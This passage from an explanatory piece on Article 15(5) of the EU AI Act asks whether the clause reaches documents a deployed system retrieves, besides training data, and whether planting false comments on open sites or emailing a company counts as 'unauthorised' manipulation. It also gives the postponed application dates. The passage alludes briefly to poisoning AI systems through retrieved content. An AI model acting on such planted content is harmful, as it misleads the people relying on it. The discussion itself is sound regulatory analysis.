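The article explicitly mentions training data but not documents that a finished system retrieves, though its general requirement could still cover them. It is less clear how "unauthorised" applies to someone who posts a false comment on a site where anyone may comment, or who emails a company.

The duties in Article 15(5) will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed both through an amending law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
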